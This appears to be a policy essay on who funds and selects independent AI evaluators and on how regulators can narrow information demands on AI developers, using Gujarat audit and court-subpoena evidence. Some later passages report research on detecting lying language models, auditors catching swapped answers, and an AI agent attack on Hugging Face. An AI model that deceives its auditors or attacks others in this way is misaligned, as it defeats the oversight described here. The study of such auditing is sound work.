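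If someone other than the developer picks the next auditor, p falls, possibly to zero. If someone regularly rechecks auditors' work, q rises, and at q = 20%, softening the report would risk $1.2 million. Paying the auditor more doesn't help by itself, because a bigger fee from the same developer raises V.

### Who selects, pays and sets the scope

| Payment model | Who selects the auditor | Who pays | Who can end the arrangement | Who controls the scope |
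|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct fee | The developer | The developer | The developer, subject to the contract | The developer and the auditor, unless a law sets it |
| Free credits and access, no fee | The developer and the auditor, by agreement | The auditor's own funders, with computing power from the developer | Either side | Both, but the developer decides what to share |
| Philanthropic grants | Donors decide whom to fund | Donors | Donors, by not renewing | The auditor, within the terms of the grant |
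| Pooled fund | The fund's managers, or the developer from an approved list | Several companies or governments | The fund's managers | The fund's managers or a regulator |
| Assigned and paid by the state | The state | Taxpayers or an industry levy | The state | The state, within its legal powers |

Changing who pays may achieve little if the developer keeps its other powers over the auditor. A developer that pays into a fund but still picks its own auditor can reward leniency almost as easily as before, and one that pays nothing can still threaten to withdraw access. Funding models also overlap, since a nonprofit may use grants for salaries and free credits for testing.

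### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on these arrangements comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, which has required outside audits of its more polluting factories since 1996. Originally, each factory hired and paid its own auditor. The rules looked strict. Audit teams had to get recertified every two years and could audit at most 15 plants a year. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the state's pollution regulator could decertify auditors that filed false reports.

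*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid only about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, would have cost about 40,000 rupees. Auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees. At those prices, some auditors can't have been taking all the samples.

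The researchers ran an experiment with the regulator in 2009 and 2010, on 473 plants around the state's two largest cities. They moved 233 randomly chosen plants to a new system and left 240 under the old one. Under the new system, the researchers picked each plant's auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, typically about ten days later. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

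| | Plant chooses and pays | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Average fee, in rupees | About 24,000 | 45,000 |
| Readings that auditors reported as within the legal limit | 83% | 68% |
| Readings that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Smoke-particle readings that auditors put at 75% to 100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |

Under the old system, auditors tended to report false readings just below the limit, presumably because a plant that looked too clean would attract attention. They reported 73% of smoke-particle readings in the narrow band below the limit. When the measurements were repeated, only 19% fell in that band and 59% exceeded the limit.

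Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants where the researchers had assigned and paid them. This makes it unlikely that the new system simply attracted more honest firms.

Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their readings were on average 0.21 standard deviations lower. J-PAL, a research network to which the experimenters belong, puts the drop at 28% in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. The improvement came mostly from water pollution and from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear because the regulator saved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off the electricity, for very high readings. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Part of the drop is due to a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping their readings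 reduces the drop to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. I therefore put more weight on the reporting result than on the pollution result.

The Gujarat experiment is good evidence for the whole package of changes but much weaker evidence for pooled money alone, because the researchers changed the choice of auditor, the source and size of the fee, and the checking all at once. The experiment therefore can't show how much each change contributed. Reported pollution at the treated plants jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers didn't randomize its timing. They also doubt that a central pool would have worked without random assignment, because plants would still have looked for lenient auditors.

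When the state adopted random assignment more widely in 2015, it went back to charging the plants. According to J-PAL, software now picks the auditor, with no say from the plant or officials, and the plant pays a fixed price. This was a policy choice, not a second experiment, but it shows that a company can fund its own audit without choosing the auditor or negotiating the price.

Parts of the package would be harder to copy for frontier AI. Repeating an interview with a nervous engineer is much less useful than rerunning a test. A second team can rerun a test if the developer keeps the same version of the model available, and the cost would be tolerable. If testing made up half of a $1 million audit, repeating a fifth of the tests would add about $100,000.

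Random assignment also needs several auditors that can do the same job. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment and 34 in the second, whereas AI evaluators tend to specialize. SecureBio, for example, focuses on biological risks, and Apollo Research on deception by models. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year when it's expensive to learn a client's business, as it surely is at a frontier developer.

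### Credit ratings

A company or bank that sells bonds usually pays an agency to rate how likely it is to repay them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, sellers could effectively shop around for the rating they wanted. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, warns in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that AI auditing could repeat this mistake.

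Two studies that Duflo and colleagues cite support the comparison. Griffin and Tang (2011) studied one agency's ratings of CDOs (securities backed by pools of other debts). The agency's internal surveillance team judged the CDOs more accurately than the more business-minded team that set the ratings, and the gap between their assessments predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more of their business at stake. Neither study is a randomized experiment, but both found what one would expect if fees influenced ratings.

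In 2008 New York's attorney general got the credit rating agencies to agree to charge bond sellers upfront. An agency that has already been paid loses less if the seller dislikes its rating. But the seller can still take its next bond to another agency, so the agreement left most of the incentive to be lenient in place.

The pressure on auditors to please their clients may well be stronger in AI. In Gujarat, an audit team with a full load of 15 plants would lose about 7% of its work if one plant dropped it. An AI auditor with four equally large clients would lose 25% if one left. Mistakes are also harder to expose in AI. Investors eventually learn whether a bond pays out, but an auditor that overlooks a dangerous flaw in a model may look competent for years because nobody has triggered the flaw.

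### How AI evaluators are paid now

#### Direct fees

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that staff from Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, would work inside the company to test its safeguards and its models' behavior. According to CNBC (2026), Anthropic said it would pay Accenture directly because the work was important and urgent. It added that there was no settled system for funding independent evaluation and that long-term funding should come from "pooled or government sources".

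Accenture has more than the evaluation fee at stake. It also works with another part of Anthropic to promote the use of AI tools in business, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. To use invented figures, if the evaluation earned Accenture $2 million and the other work $20 million, a critical report could put $22 million at risk. Partly for this reason, US law restricts the other services that financial auditors can sell to the companies they audit. A similar restriction would be sensible for AI evaluators, though it might rule out some of the large firms that have enough staff to do the work.

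Government licenses are another possible safeguard. Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, a nonprofit that helped draft the FRONTIER Act. He told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators could come to depend on large AI companies for revenue and start "rubber-stamping stuff". A license gives the auditor something to lose, so it raises L. But Gujarat's auditors had licenses, and they falsified more than a quarter of their readings while hardly anyone checked. Licensing probably needs to come with routine rechecking.

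#### Free credits and access

METR doesn't accept compensation for its risk assessments or model evaluations, but it uses a significant amount of free computing credits from developers for evaluations and for its own research and engineering. According to NPR, METR has disclosed that the credits and its work with unreleased models give it a reason to stay on cordial terms with AI companies.

Access is harder to replace than credits. METR used $400,000 of credits to investigate OpenAI's agents, which is about 3% of the $13.6 million it received in contributions in 2024, so it could have paid for them itself if necessary. But it couldn't have bought OpenAI's internal transcripts from anyone else. An evaluator that pays for all its own tokens could therefore still worry about losing access if it annoys the developer.

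Evaluators tell Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a Democratic member of California's State Assembly, that they have to be careful "because we want them to let us back in", according to Jefferson Public Radio. She asks what they avoid saying to keep their access and contracts. Her concern applies to unpaid evaluators too, since they also need access, but she doesn't give an example of a finding that someone left out.

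A developer can also limit an evaluator's work even when it isn't paying the evaluator. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with its Astra model before release, but SecureBio got four. The standard SecureBio follows for disclosing its working conditions says that at least 20 are often necessary. SecureBio narrowed its assessment to fit the time it had. That may have been the only practical choice, but readers can easily mistake a narrow report for a finding that the model is safe unless the evaluator discloses the limits, as SecureBio did.

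An evaluator also depends on employees who are willing to talk. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, but OpenAI disputed this. Whoever is right, other employees may now be more cautious with evaluators, and changing who pays the evaluator wouldn't change that.

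#### Embedded evaluators

Under an October arrangement, Anthropic gives six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the terms but doesn't mention a fee. CNBC had reported that METR and other nonprofits planned to use their own money to pilot parts of embedded evaluation, which fits METR's policy.

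Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or its own practices. It can require narrow redactions, and METR can publicly question those redactions without revealing the redacted material. That gives METR much more freedom than evaluators in the lowest of Anthropic's three access tiers, who need the company's approval to publish.

SecureBio, which is in that lowest tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and broader publication rights after the review. This is a reasonable way to build trust with a new partner, but it also lets Anthropic reward a review it likes, whether or not it pays for the review.

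In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organizations can publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. METR's policy is not to accept a fee. It doesn't seem to be public whether the other three receive one. It should be, because readers need to know whether a company paid for the report they are reading.

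#### Grants

METR can turn down fees because it has donors. In August 2026 it announced about $71 million in commitments over the previous six months, more than five times its contributions in all of 2024. METR lists foundations, wealthy individuals and UK AISI among its supporters, and earns a little from a contract to advise the European AI Office. It can't accept donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. METR's *Why donate?* argues that having a wide range of donors keeps its evaluations independent, which makes sense because no single donor can then threaten its survival.

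Grants let an evaluator choose its own questions. In 2025, METR evaluated several models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba without either company's involvement, since anyone could download the models. METR also designed an exercise to be repeated periodically instead of before each product launch. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the exercise, which led to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). An evaluator with a commercial contract might have found it harder to get four competitors to agree to such an exercise.

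Donors can also create bias. People who fund research on AI risks are mostly worried about those risks, so an evaluator might expect alarming findings to raise more money than reassuring ones. I know of no evidence that this has affected METR's work, and its published methods make exaggeration easier to catch. But a company that received a bad report could reasonably ask who funded it.

The bigger limitation of philanthropic funding is its size. Elizabeth Barnes of METR explains that METR has to compete with AI companies for staff, because checking the companies' safety arguments takes people who could work for them. If five developers each needed 30 full-time auditors at $300,000 a year, the total would be $45 million a year, which METR's new commitments would cover for about 19 months. Philanthropy can pay for pilots and for work on awkward questions that nobody else will fund, but it would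 be strange for charities to pay permanently for the oversight of some of the world's most valuable companies.

### How a pooled fund could work

Siegel-Singh wants companies and governments to pool money to pay evaluators, so that developers no longer pay them directly. Anthropic supports the same idea in its statement about long-term funding. Its endorsement is useful because a large developer would presumably have to contribute, but it requires little of Anthropic until somebody sets up a fund.

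Pooling developers' payments changes the incentives. Suppose five developers each have to pay $4 million a year into a fund, which pays for ten audits at $2 million each. The fund's managers choose an auditor for each job, set the scope and pay when the work is finished. A developer that dislikes its report still owes $4 million the next year and has no say over who gets the next contract. The auditor's fee depends on the managers, who have no obvious reason to prefer a clean report.

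A voluntary fund would offer less protection, because an angry developer could leave. If ten auditors each did one audit and split the loss equally, the departure would cost the critical auditor $400,000, compared with the $2 million it would lose if the developer were its client and dropped it. The developer could also stay in the fund but refuse to give the auditor access. Compulsory contributions therefore need to come with a legal duty to give access, or some other strong reason to cooperate.

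Under the ARI blueprint, developers would still choose some of the auditors that the fund pays. But the government would eventually assign a second auditor to each risk area. This would work a little like the repeat measurements in Gujarat, since an auditor that left out a serious problem could expect the other one to report it.

Brundage and colleagues list several other possible sources of money, including insurers, an industry levy and business customers in high-stakes sectors. They don't recommend one model because there is little evidence on which works best. They want companies and auditors to disclose their financial relationships, use standard contract terms so that companies can't shop for favorable auditors, and observe cooling-off periods when people move between industry and audit jobs.

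These safeguards are worth having under any payment model, but the cooling-off periods would make qualified auditors harder to find. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that the specialized workforce was only a few hundred full-time people. Many of the best candidates have worked for a developer or expect to, so a two-year ban could exclude the people who know where to look for problems.

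They also think insurers deserve particular attention, because an insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk. That is a good reason to trust insurers' auditors on ordinary losses, such as a faulty product that costs customers $50 million. It's less convincing for catastrophes, because an insurer whose policy pays out at most $500 million has little financial reason to care whether an accident causes $1 billion of harm or $100 billion.

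In a September letter, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators asked developers to give several evaluation groups the same access as their own safety employees. This would help even without a fund. If three groups can see the same evidence, a developer gains less by dropping the harshest one, and each group risks embarrassment if it misses what the others report.

### Objections to pooling

#### Prices

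A company that spends its own money has a reason to compare quotes and question the hours billed. The managers of a fund have less reason to, because the money isn't theirs and the developers that supply it can't refuse to pay. Auditors could gradually raise their prices or add unnecessary work.

This is a real cost, but Gujarat shows the risk of strong price competition. Plants there paid little more than half of what a proper audit cost because they accepted made-up numbers. A high price can be worth paying if it buys accurate information. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that Gujarat's new system cost about $1,300 more per plant and brought benefits of $7,300, mostly from lower pollution.

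A fund could set fixed fees for standard work, as the researchers did in Gujarat, but AI audits vary much more than factory visits. An auditor on a flat fee loses money by investigating something odd it finds on the last day, while one paid by the hour earns more by working slowly. I'd combine a fixed fee for the planned work with a reserve that the auditor can draw on after explaining what it found. METR's investigators needed six days at OpenAI instead of two, and any payment system should make such extensions easy.

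#### Speed

In NPR's report, Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, an AI safety nonprofit, says outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its release. If a fund took six weeks to compare bids and approve a contract, the model would be released before the auditor started.

The fund can mostly avoid this by assigning auditors before anyone knows which model is coming. It could sign two-year contracts with a group of approved auditors, assign one or more to each developer, and agree on daily rates and security rules in advance. When a new model arrived, the fund could then start the audit with a phone call. Unusual requests, such as a test that needs expertise the approved auditors lack, would still take longer.

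#### Governance

Deciding who runs the fund will probably cause the most trouble. If developers get votes in proportion to their contributions, the largest companies could again control their own auditors. Government appointees might be lenient with a company that supplies the army. Evaluators know the work best, but they would be awarding money to themselves and their competitors.

Freedman told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organizations worldwide, so knowledgeable board members without ties to any of them will be hard to find. People from fields with a tradition of outside inspection, such as aviation or nuclear safety, could fill some seats. They would need technical advice, but not necessarily from the companies the fund audits.

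A single fund would also have a lot of power over auditors. An auditor that falls out with one developer can still work for another if developers pay fees directly, but may have no clients left if it offends a board that pays for every audit. The board might not care about protecting any particular developer, but it could prefer auditors who use familiar methods and don't embarrass it. Publishing the reasons for each award and keeping some philanthropic money outside the fund for people who think the board is wrong would both help.

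Developers would also dispute their contributions. Meta and TikTok went to court over how the European Commission calculated their supervisory fees, and AI developers could do the same. Auditors would still need paying while a case is pending, so the fund should probably collect a year's money in advance.

### Auditors assigned and paid by the state

The state can avoid some of these arguments by choosing the auditors, paying them and setting the scope. The developer then can't use money to reward or punish an auditor. If the law also compels access, the developer can't threaten to shut the auditor out either. No frontier developer is subject to all of these conditions today. UK AISI is publicly funded but can't compel access.

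State auditors have to please the government rather than the developer. A minister who wants to attract AI investment could cut the budget after a damaging report, or quietly steer auditors toward less important questions. Long appointments and multi-year budgets would make this pressure harder to apply. A right to publish without a minister's approval would help too, although some findings, such as instructions for exploiting a security flaw, need to stay secret.

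If official salaries are half of what developers offer, the state will struggle to hire people who can challenge a company's technical claims. It could instead contract with private auditors at market rates and cover the cost with an industry levy. Developers would still supply the money, as Gujarat's factories do now, but they couldn't use it to choose a lenient auditor.

Officials shouldn't necessarily choose the auditor for each job either. A company that can't influence its auditor directly may lobby the official who assigns one, which is a good reason to let software choose at random, as in Gujarat. If only three auditors were qualified to assess biological risks and one had a conflict of interest, a random choice between the other two would still be harder for a developer to influence than an official's decision.

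## Ways to narrow demands without moving money

Charging the requester is only one way to discourage overbroad requests. A judge can refuse to enforce them, another office can review them before they go out, or the two sides can look for a cheaper way to answer the same question. If these methods worked well enough, thresholds, invoices and reimbursement funds would be unnecessary.

### Court review of US agency demands

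Most US federal agencies can't enforce their own subpoenas, which are legally binding demands for documents or testimony. If a company refuses, the agency has to ask a federal court to order it to comply, and the company can then argue that the demand goes too far.

Judge Robinson (1978), writing for a federal appeals court in Washington in *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Arthur Young & Company*, set out three tests for an agency's demand for documents. The investigation must fall within the agency's powers, the demand must be reasonably specific, and the documents must be reasonably relevant. Relevance is easy to show, because the court saw no real difference between "relevant" and "not clearly irrelevant". The agency also decides how broad its investigation is, so it can ask broad questions if it opens a broad investigation. It can even investigate a company it doesn't suspect, to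 make sure the company is obeying the law.

The case began when the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) suspected managers of SCA Services, a waste disposal company, of looting it. Among other things, SCA had apparently bought land from its former president at prices inflated by about $2.5 million. The SEC subpoenaed SCA's auditor, Arthur Young, for 14 categories of documents covering six years. The demand extended to all of SCA's roughly 6,900 staff and to 29 other people and organizations.

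Arthur Young said its employees would have to go through 2,000 binders and over 200 correspondence files in more than 15 offices. It put the cost at over $100,000, or more than half a million in today's dollars. That included $84,000 for copying, enough for 420,000 pages at the firm's rate of 20 cents each. The court agreed that this was a great deal of work but enforced the subpoena. Robinson wrote that when documents are relevant to an authorized investigation, proof of an excessive burden is "hard to come by".

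US courts generally reject a claim that a request is too burdensome unless complying would seriously disrupt the company's normal business. A developer with $5 billion in revenue could hardly argue that a $400,000 search would do that. Court review therefore protects frontier developers from extreme demands and from agencies that exceed their powers, but not from a request that costs $400,000 to answer but is worth only $50,000.

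Arthur Young also weakened its case by refusing to say whether it had ever worked for the 29 other people and organizations. If it hadn't, complying with that part of the demand would have cost it almost nothing. A developer that wants a judge to believe its cost estimate has a similar reason to explain what data it holds.

The judgment does allow a court to make the agency pay once the cost goes beyond what the company should fairly bear. Companies must absorb reasonable expenses themselves because they have a general duty to respond to the government. The two sides should try to agree first. If they can't, the judge decides whether the agency should contribute, how much and when. The company has to prove its costs and can ask for payment in stages as it hands over documents.

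This rule sets a threshold but doesn't give a number. The court didn't order the SEC to pay anything, because the SEC might want fewer copies than Arthur Young expected and 20 cents a page might be too much. According to Environmental Law Reporter (1979), another appeals court also left the amount open. It upheld an environmental agency's request for information and rejected the company's claim that answering would be involuntary servitude, but sent the question of reimbursement back to the trial judge.

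Agencies sometimes narrow their demands before a judge rules. A New York trial court's opinion in *FTC v. Rockefeller* (1977) describes how banks objected to subpoenas for an FTC study of the energy industry. The FTC rejected their arguments about its authority and relevance, but it narrowed some of the demands that the banks called unduly burdensome. This kind of appeal to senior officials is cheap and fast, and the officials know the investigation better than a judge does. But they also want the investigation to succeed, so they may side with their own staff too readily.

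### Checks before a request goes out

The Paperwork Reduction Act of 1980 requires most US federal agencies to get approval from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) before asking ten or more people or companies the same questions. The agency must estimate how many hours the answers will take, explain why it needs them, and normally invite public comments for 60 days. OMB then allows another 30 days for comments and can refuse the request. If an agency skips this process, the government can't penalize anyone for failing to answer.

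The law requires estimates like the Commerce Department's figure of 5,000 hours for its proposed quarterly reports. Writing one makes officials consider a cost that never appears in their budget, which is also the purpose of a charge. But the estimates can be badly wrong, as the Government Accountability Office found when it reviewed 200 of them. A White House that opposes AI regulation could also use its veto to block good questions along with bad ones.

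The limit of ten fits frontier AI poorly because there are few developers. The FTC sent its January 2024 order on AI partnerships to only five companies. Regulations presume that questions sent to most of an industry reach at least ten companies, but a law written for frontier developers could set a lower limit, such as three.

The act exempts investigations of particular companies, which is sensible because waiting 90 days for comments would be too slow after an incident like the attack on Hugging Face. It still requires prior approval for broad, routine questions to many companies, where the value of an answer is easiest to predict. For those demands, prior approval could plausibly have much of the same effect as a charge.

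The EU AI Act has no comparable approval step, but it requires that any additional information be necessary for assessing compliance, which is stricter than a relevance test. A document can be relevant even when the Commission already has enough evidence without it. However, the Commission applies this test to its own requests, and a court would review them only later. In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice annulled requests that the Commission had sent to cement makers in a competition case, because the Commission had explained their purpose too vaguely for such extensive questions. The requests dated from 2011, so the ruling came too late to save the companies any work.

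The optional structured dialogue before a request could save more. The Commission can hold a similar dialogue before asking for access to a model, to learn about the developer's own tests and safeguards. A law could make the dialogue compulsory for any request likely to cost more than, say, $200,000, with a limit of ten working days and an exception for emergencies. The limit matters because a developer under investigation may want to prolong the dialogue.

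### What an outside judge can't know

A judge who limits a request has to compare its cost with its value. Elliott objects that judges know less than the parties about what information is worth. Moss (2009) argues in *Litigation Discovery Cannot Be Optimal but Could Be Better* that judges can't make the comparison well, however careful they are.

The cost of a search is easier to estimate than its benefit, because companies that object to a search usually supply figures. To estimate the benefit, a judge needs to know how much is at stake, how likely the plaintiff is to be right, and how far the evidence would change the chance of winning. In a $1 million case, evidence that raises the plaintiff's chance of winning by ten percentage points is worth about $100,000 to the plaintiff. But the judge can't know whether the evidence will add ten points or none without seeing it.

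Evidence also matters most in close cases, but early in a lawsuit the judge can't tell which cases are close, because plaintiffs with weak claims insist that their claims are strong. Moss concludes that judges therefore treat similar-looking cases alike, which gives weak cases too much discovery and strong cases too little. Individual cases can then be wrongly decided even if judges are right on average.

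#### Payments that would reveal the value

The parties may know more than the judge. *Can Simple Mechanism Design Results be Used to Implement the Proportionality Standard* (Gelbach, 2015) examines whether a court could design payments that make them reveal what they know.

Suppose a search costs a company $50,000, and the evidence could improve the plaintiff's case by either $20,000 or $100,000. Each side privately guesses which it will be. (The figures are invented, but the structure is Gelbach's.) By their own estimates, the search is worth doing only if the plaintiff expects to gain more than the company expects to lose, including the cost of the search. That happens when the plaintiff expects to gain $100,000 and the company expects only $20,000 in damage, for a total loss of $70,000.

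Gelbach shows that a court could set payments under which both sides do best by telling the truth and only worthwhile searches go ahead. The payments would balance on average, and neither side would expect to lose by taking part. The method works because the two sides' hunches about the evidence tend to match, so the court can check each side's report against the other's. But the court would already have to know the cost of the search, the possible values of the evidence, and how often the hunches agree, and Gelbach doubts that any real court could.

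An auction needs much less information. Both sides bid for the right to decide whether the search happens, and the winner pays the loser's bid to the court. In the example, the plaintiff bids $100,000, the company bids $70,000, and the plaintiff pays $70,000 for the search. Neither side gains by lying, because a bid affects who wins but not what the winner pays. Gelbach objects that plaintiffs would be much worse off, because they can currently demand a search without paying the company for it.

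An auction would work very badly for a safety regulator, because the developer with the most to hide would bid the most. A developer with an expected fine of $15 million, as in the earlier example, would pay up to that amount to keep its logs private, and few agencies could match the bid.

The court could instead name a price and let each side accept or reject it. This is simple but works only if the price is about right. At $60,000, the company in the example would refuse the search if it had the right to, even though the plaintiff would gladly pay $80,000. Or each side could name a price and the court could split the difference, but both would have a reason to bluff. The plaintiff might offer $75,000 while the company held out for $80,000, and a worthwhile search wouldn't happen.

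#### What a specialist regulator knows

A specialist regulator can judge the value of information better than a court can, because it questions the same few developers every year and can employ people who understand the answers. Over time it learns which answers changed its decisions and which ones nobody read. It still faces part of Moss's problem, since it can't be sure what an answer will reveal before seeing it, and it knows much less than the developer about what an answer will cost to produce.

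The regulator could use what each side knows by offering the developer a menu of several sets of evidence that answer its question equally well. The developer would supply whichever is cheapest. It wouldn't have to prove its costs to anyone, and no judge would have to value the information. The difficulty is working out which sets of evidence are equally good.

### Trading access for data and computing power

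Goyal and colleagues measured such trade-offs in experiments that used neural networks as auditors. The experiments covered three tasks, and they ran every combination of access, data and auditor size 64 times.

In one task, which used 1,650 small models, the auditor estimated the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. In the second, which used 1,500 small models, the auditor had to notice when a developer passed off the model's response to one input as its response to another. The third was to detect lies by four language models with 24 billion to 72 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

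For the last two tasks, the score is the chance that the auditor finds a random dishonest answer more suspicious than a random honest one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1.

| Task | More queries or transcripts | A larger auditor | Deeper access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating a gap between groups | Error falls by 0.04 to 0.10, if the auditor is large enough | Error falls by 0.02 to 0.10 | Error falls by 0.01 to 0.03 |
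| Catching swapped answers | Helps up to about 100 queries per model | Rarely helps | Score rises from 0.50 to about 0.69 |
| Detecting lies | Score rises by 0.17 without internal access, 0.06 with it | Score rises by at most 0.035 with the most transcripts | First internal layer adds 0.13, each further layer 0.01 or less |

In the results for lies, auditors with 3,000 transcripts and no view of the model's internals scored 0.90 on average, while those with 100 transcripts and one internal layer scored 0.92. A regulator that needed a score of about 0.90 could let the developer choose between preparing 2,900 more transcripts and exposing one layer. If it needed 0.98, it would have to require both the 3,000 transcripts and the layer. Demanding every layer would usually be overbroad because the deeper layers added so little, although one of the four models was an exception.

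The other tasks suggest when a regulator should refuse a substitute. Suppose a developer says that opening a model's internals would cost $300,000 in security and staff time, while a large number of extra queries would cost $30,000. If the regulator wants to know whether the model treats two groups differently, it should probably accept the queries. If it wants to know whether the developer is swapping answers, it should refuse them, because auditors that saw only the model's final yes-or-no predictions did no better than guessing, however many they saw.

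The exact numbers shouldn't go into a regulation. The models in the first two tasks were tiny, and most of the lies in the third came from telling a model to deceive. On kinds of lies the auditors hadn't trained on, their average score with full access and the most data fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and extra transcripts often made it worse. So a regulator could accept a cheap substitute that catches only the kinds of lies it was trained on. The researchers also knew the correct answers and used them to train the auditors, which a real auditor often can't do. They measured accuracy but not dollars, so the savings in a real case would depend on the developer's costs.

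The method is more useful than the numbers, and a public institute could repeat the experiments on larger models that anyone can download, then publish which substitutions work for which questions. Negotiators already agree to such substitutions without much evidence. According to Goyal and colleagues, METR's investigators couldn't query the main model involved in the attack on Hugging Face and had about 1,200 transcripts instead. From these they could learn what the agents did, but not what the agents would have done under a different test.

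A regulator may also learn something from which option a developer chooses from a menu. Gelbach suggests that companies rarely pay plaintiffs to drop a search because the offer would make the plaintiff think there was something to find. If a developer repeatedly chose the more expensive option that showed less of its model, a regulator could reasonably wonder why.

### One answer for several regulators

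The European Commission, California and New York will soon ask the same developers about the same models. Suppose each sends similar questions that cost $300,000 to answer separately, for a total of $900,000. If the developer could write one answer for $300,000 and adapt it for each of the three regulators at $30,000 apiece, the total would be $390,000, and no regulator would have to give up a question.

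California's SB 53 does this on a small scale by letting the state accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting standard if that standard is at least as strict. Extending the idea across borders would be harder. Laws define incidents and models differently, and each extra recipient could leak trade secrets. A developer might also be less frank with UK AISI if its answers automatically went to the Commission, which, unlike AISI, can fine it.

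When three agencies write a questionnaire together, each has favorite questions and little reason to object to the others', so they would have to resist adding more. A shared mistake would also mislead all of them at once, so they should probably share routine facts, such as how a company tests its models, and keep the right to ask their own follow-up questions.

### Asking in stages

Judges can't tell early in a case how valuable evidence will be, so Moss would have them postpone expensive searches of doubtful value until summary judgment has removed the weakest cases. The company would have to preserve the evidence in the meantime. A regulator can do something similar by asking for a sample first and requesting the rest only if the sample justifies it.

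The SEC took roughly this approach with Arthur Young. Before issuing its subpoena, it asked for five groups of documents on SCA's dealings with its president. Supplying them cost the auditor a little over $15,000. The search that cost more than $100,000 came later, after the SEC formally opened an investigation.

A requester can ask for a sample first, and for the full archive only if the sample shows that it is worth having. If the sample costs $40,000, the archive costs $400,000, and there is a 20% chance that the sample will justify requesting the archive, this approach costs $120,000 on average instead of $400,000. A requester can also accept less than the full archive. In one lawsuit that Moss describes, recovering 34,000 claim forms and medical bills could have cost $80,000 and taken 4,000 hours. The plaintiff cut its request to 3,000 claims, which would cost about $7,000 if the expense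 fell in proportion, and the judge allowed the smaller request.

A sample can miss the problem. If one transcript in 100 contains a faked entry, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of missing all of them. A sample of 300 reduces that to 5%. These figures assume that the sample is random, but METR's early transcripts were the ones OpenAI had managed to find.

Stages also take time. A delay of several months may be acceptable in a lawsuit about past events, but not while a developer's agents might still be attacking someone. After a serious incident, the regulator should either ask for everything at once or leave only a few days between stages. In every case, the developer should have to keep its logs until the investigation ends.

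### Answers that AI can write

AI may reduce compliance costs more than any change in procedure. In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (Institute for Law & AI, 2026), O'Keefe and Frazier expect AI agents to test models, compile reports and correspond with regulators. They expect little saving where a rule requires human testers, physical security or a fixed waiting period. Staff time and legal review should therefore get cheaper, but a mandatory release delay would cost as much as before.

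O'Keefe and Frazier suggest that some safety rules should take effect only once AI can do most of the compliance work at an acceptable price. In their example, a law would restrict exports of models that make it much easier to engineer a pathogen. The law would take effect a month after the Commerce Secretary found a tool that could identify those models for no more than $10,000 each, with error rates of 1% or less.

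This would protect small companies, which can't spread the cost of experts over billions in revenue. But the paper acknowledges that dangerous models might arrive before the tool does. Waiting makes more sense for routine paperwork than for tests of whether a model can help someone build a weapon, and it makes no sense for accident investigations.

The paper's prediction of lower costs also assumes that the amount of regulation stays the same, which may not hold. Moss describes how lawyers demanded far more documents after photocopiers, and later computers, made them easier to copy and exchange.

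Some extra requests would be justified. In the earlier hypothetical investigation, the bulk transcripts were worth $60,000 to the public but cost the agency $20,000 and the developer $200,000. If AI cut both costs by three quarters, the total would fall to $55,000, and the request would be worth making because the transcripts' value would exceed their cost.

But cheaper reading would also tempt the agency to ask questions it used to skip. Suppose a new question is worth $10,000 to the public and to the agency, and costs the agency $5,000 and the developer $50,000. The agency will ask the question if it doesn't have to pay the developer, and three such questions would cost the developer all it had saved on the transcripts. Once AI agents do most of the reading, a shortage of staff will do little to limit an agency's requests, and a charge that would be unnecessary today could become useful.
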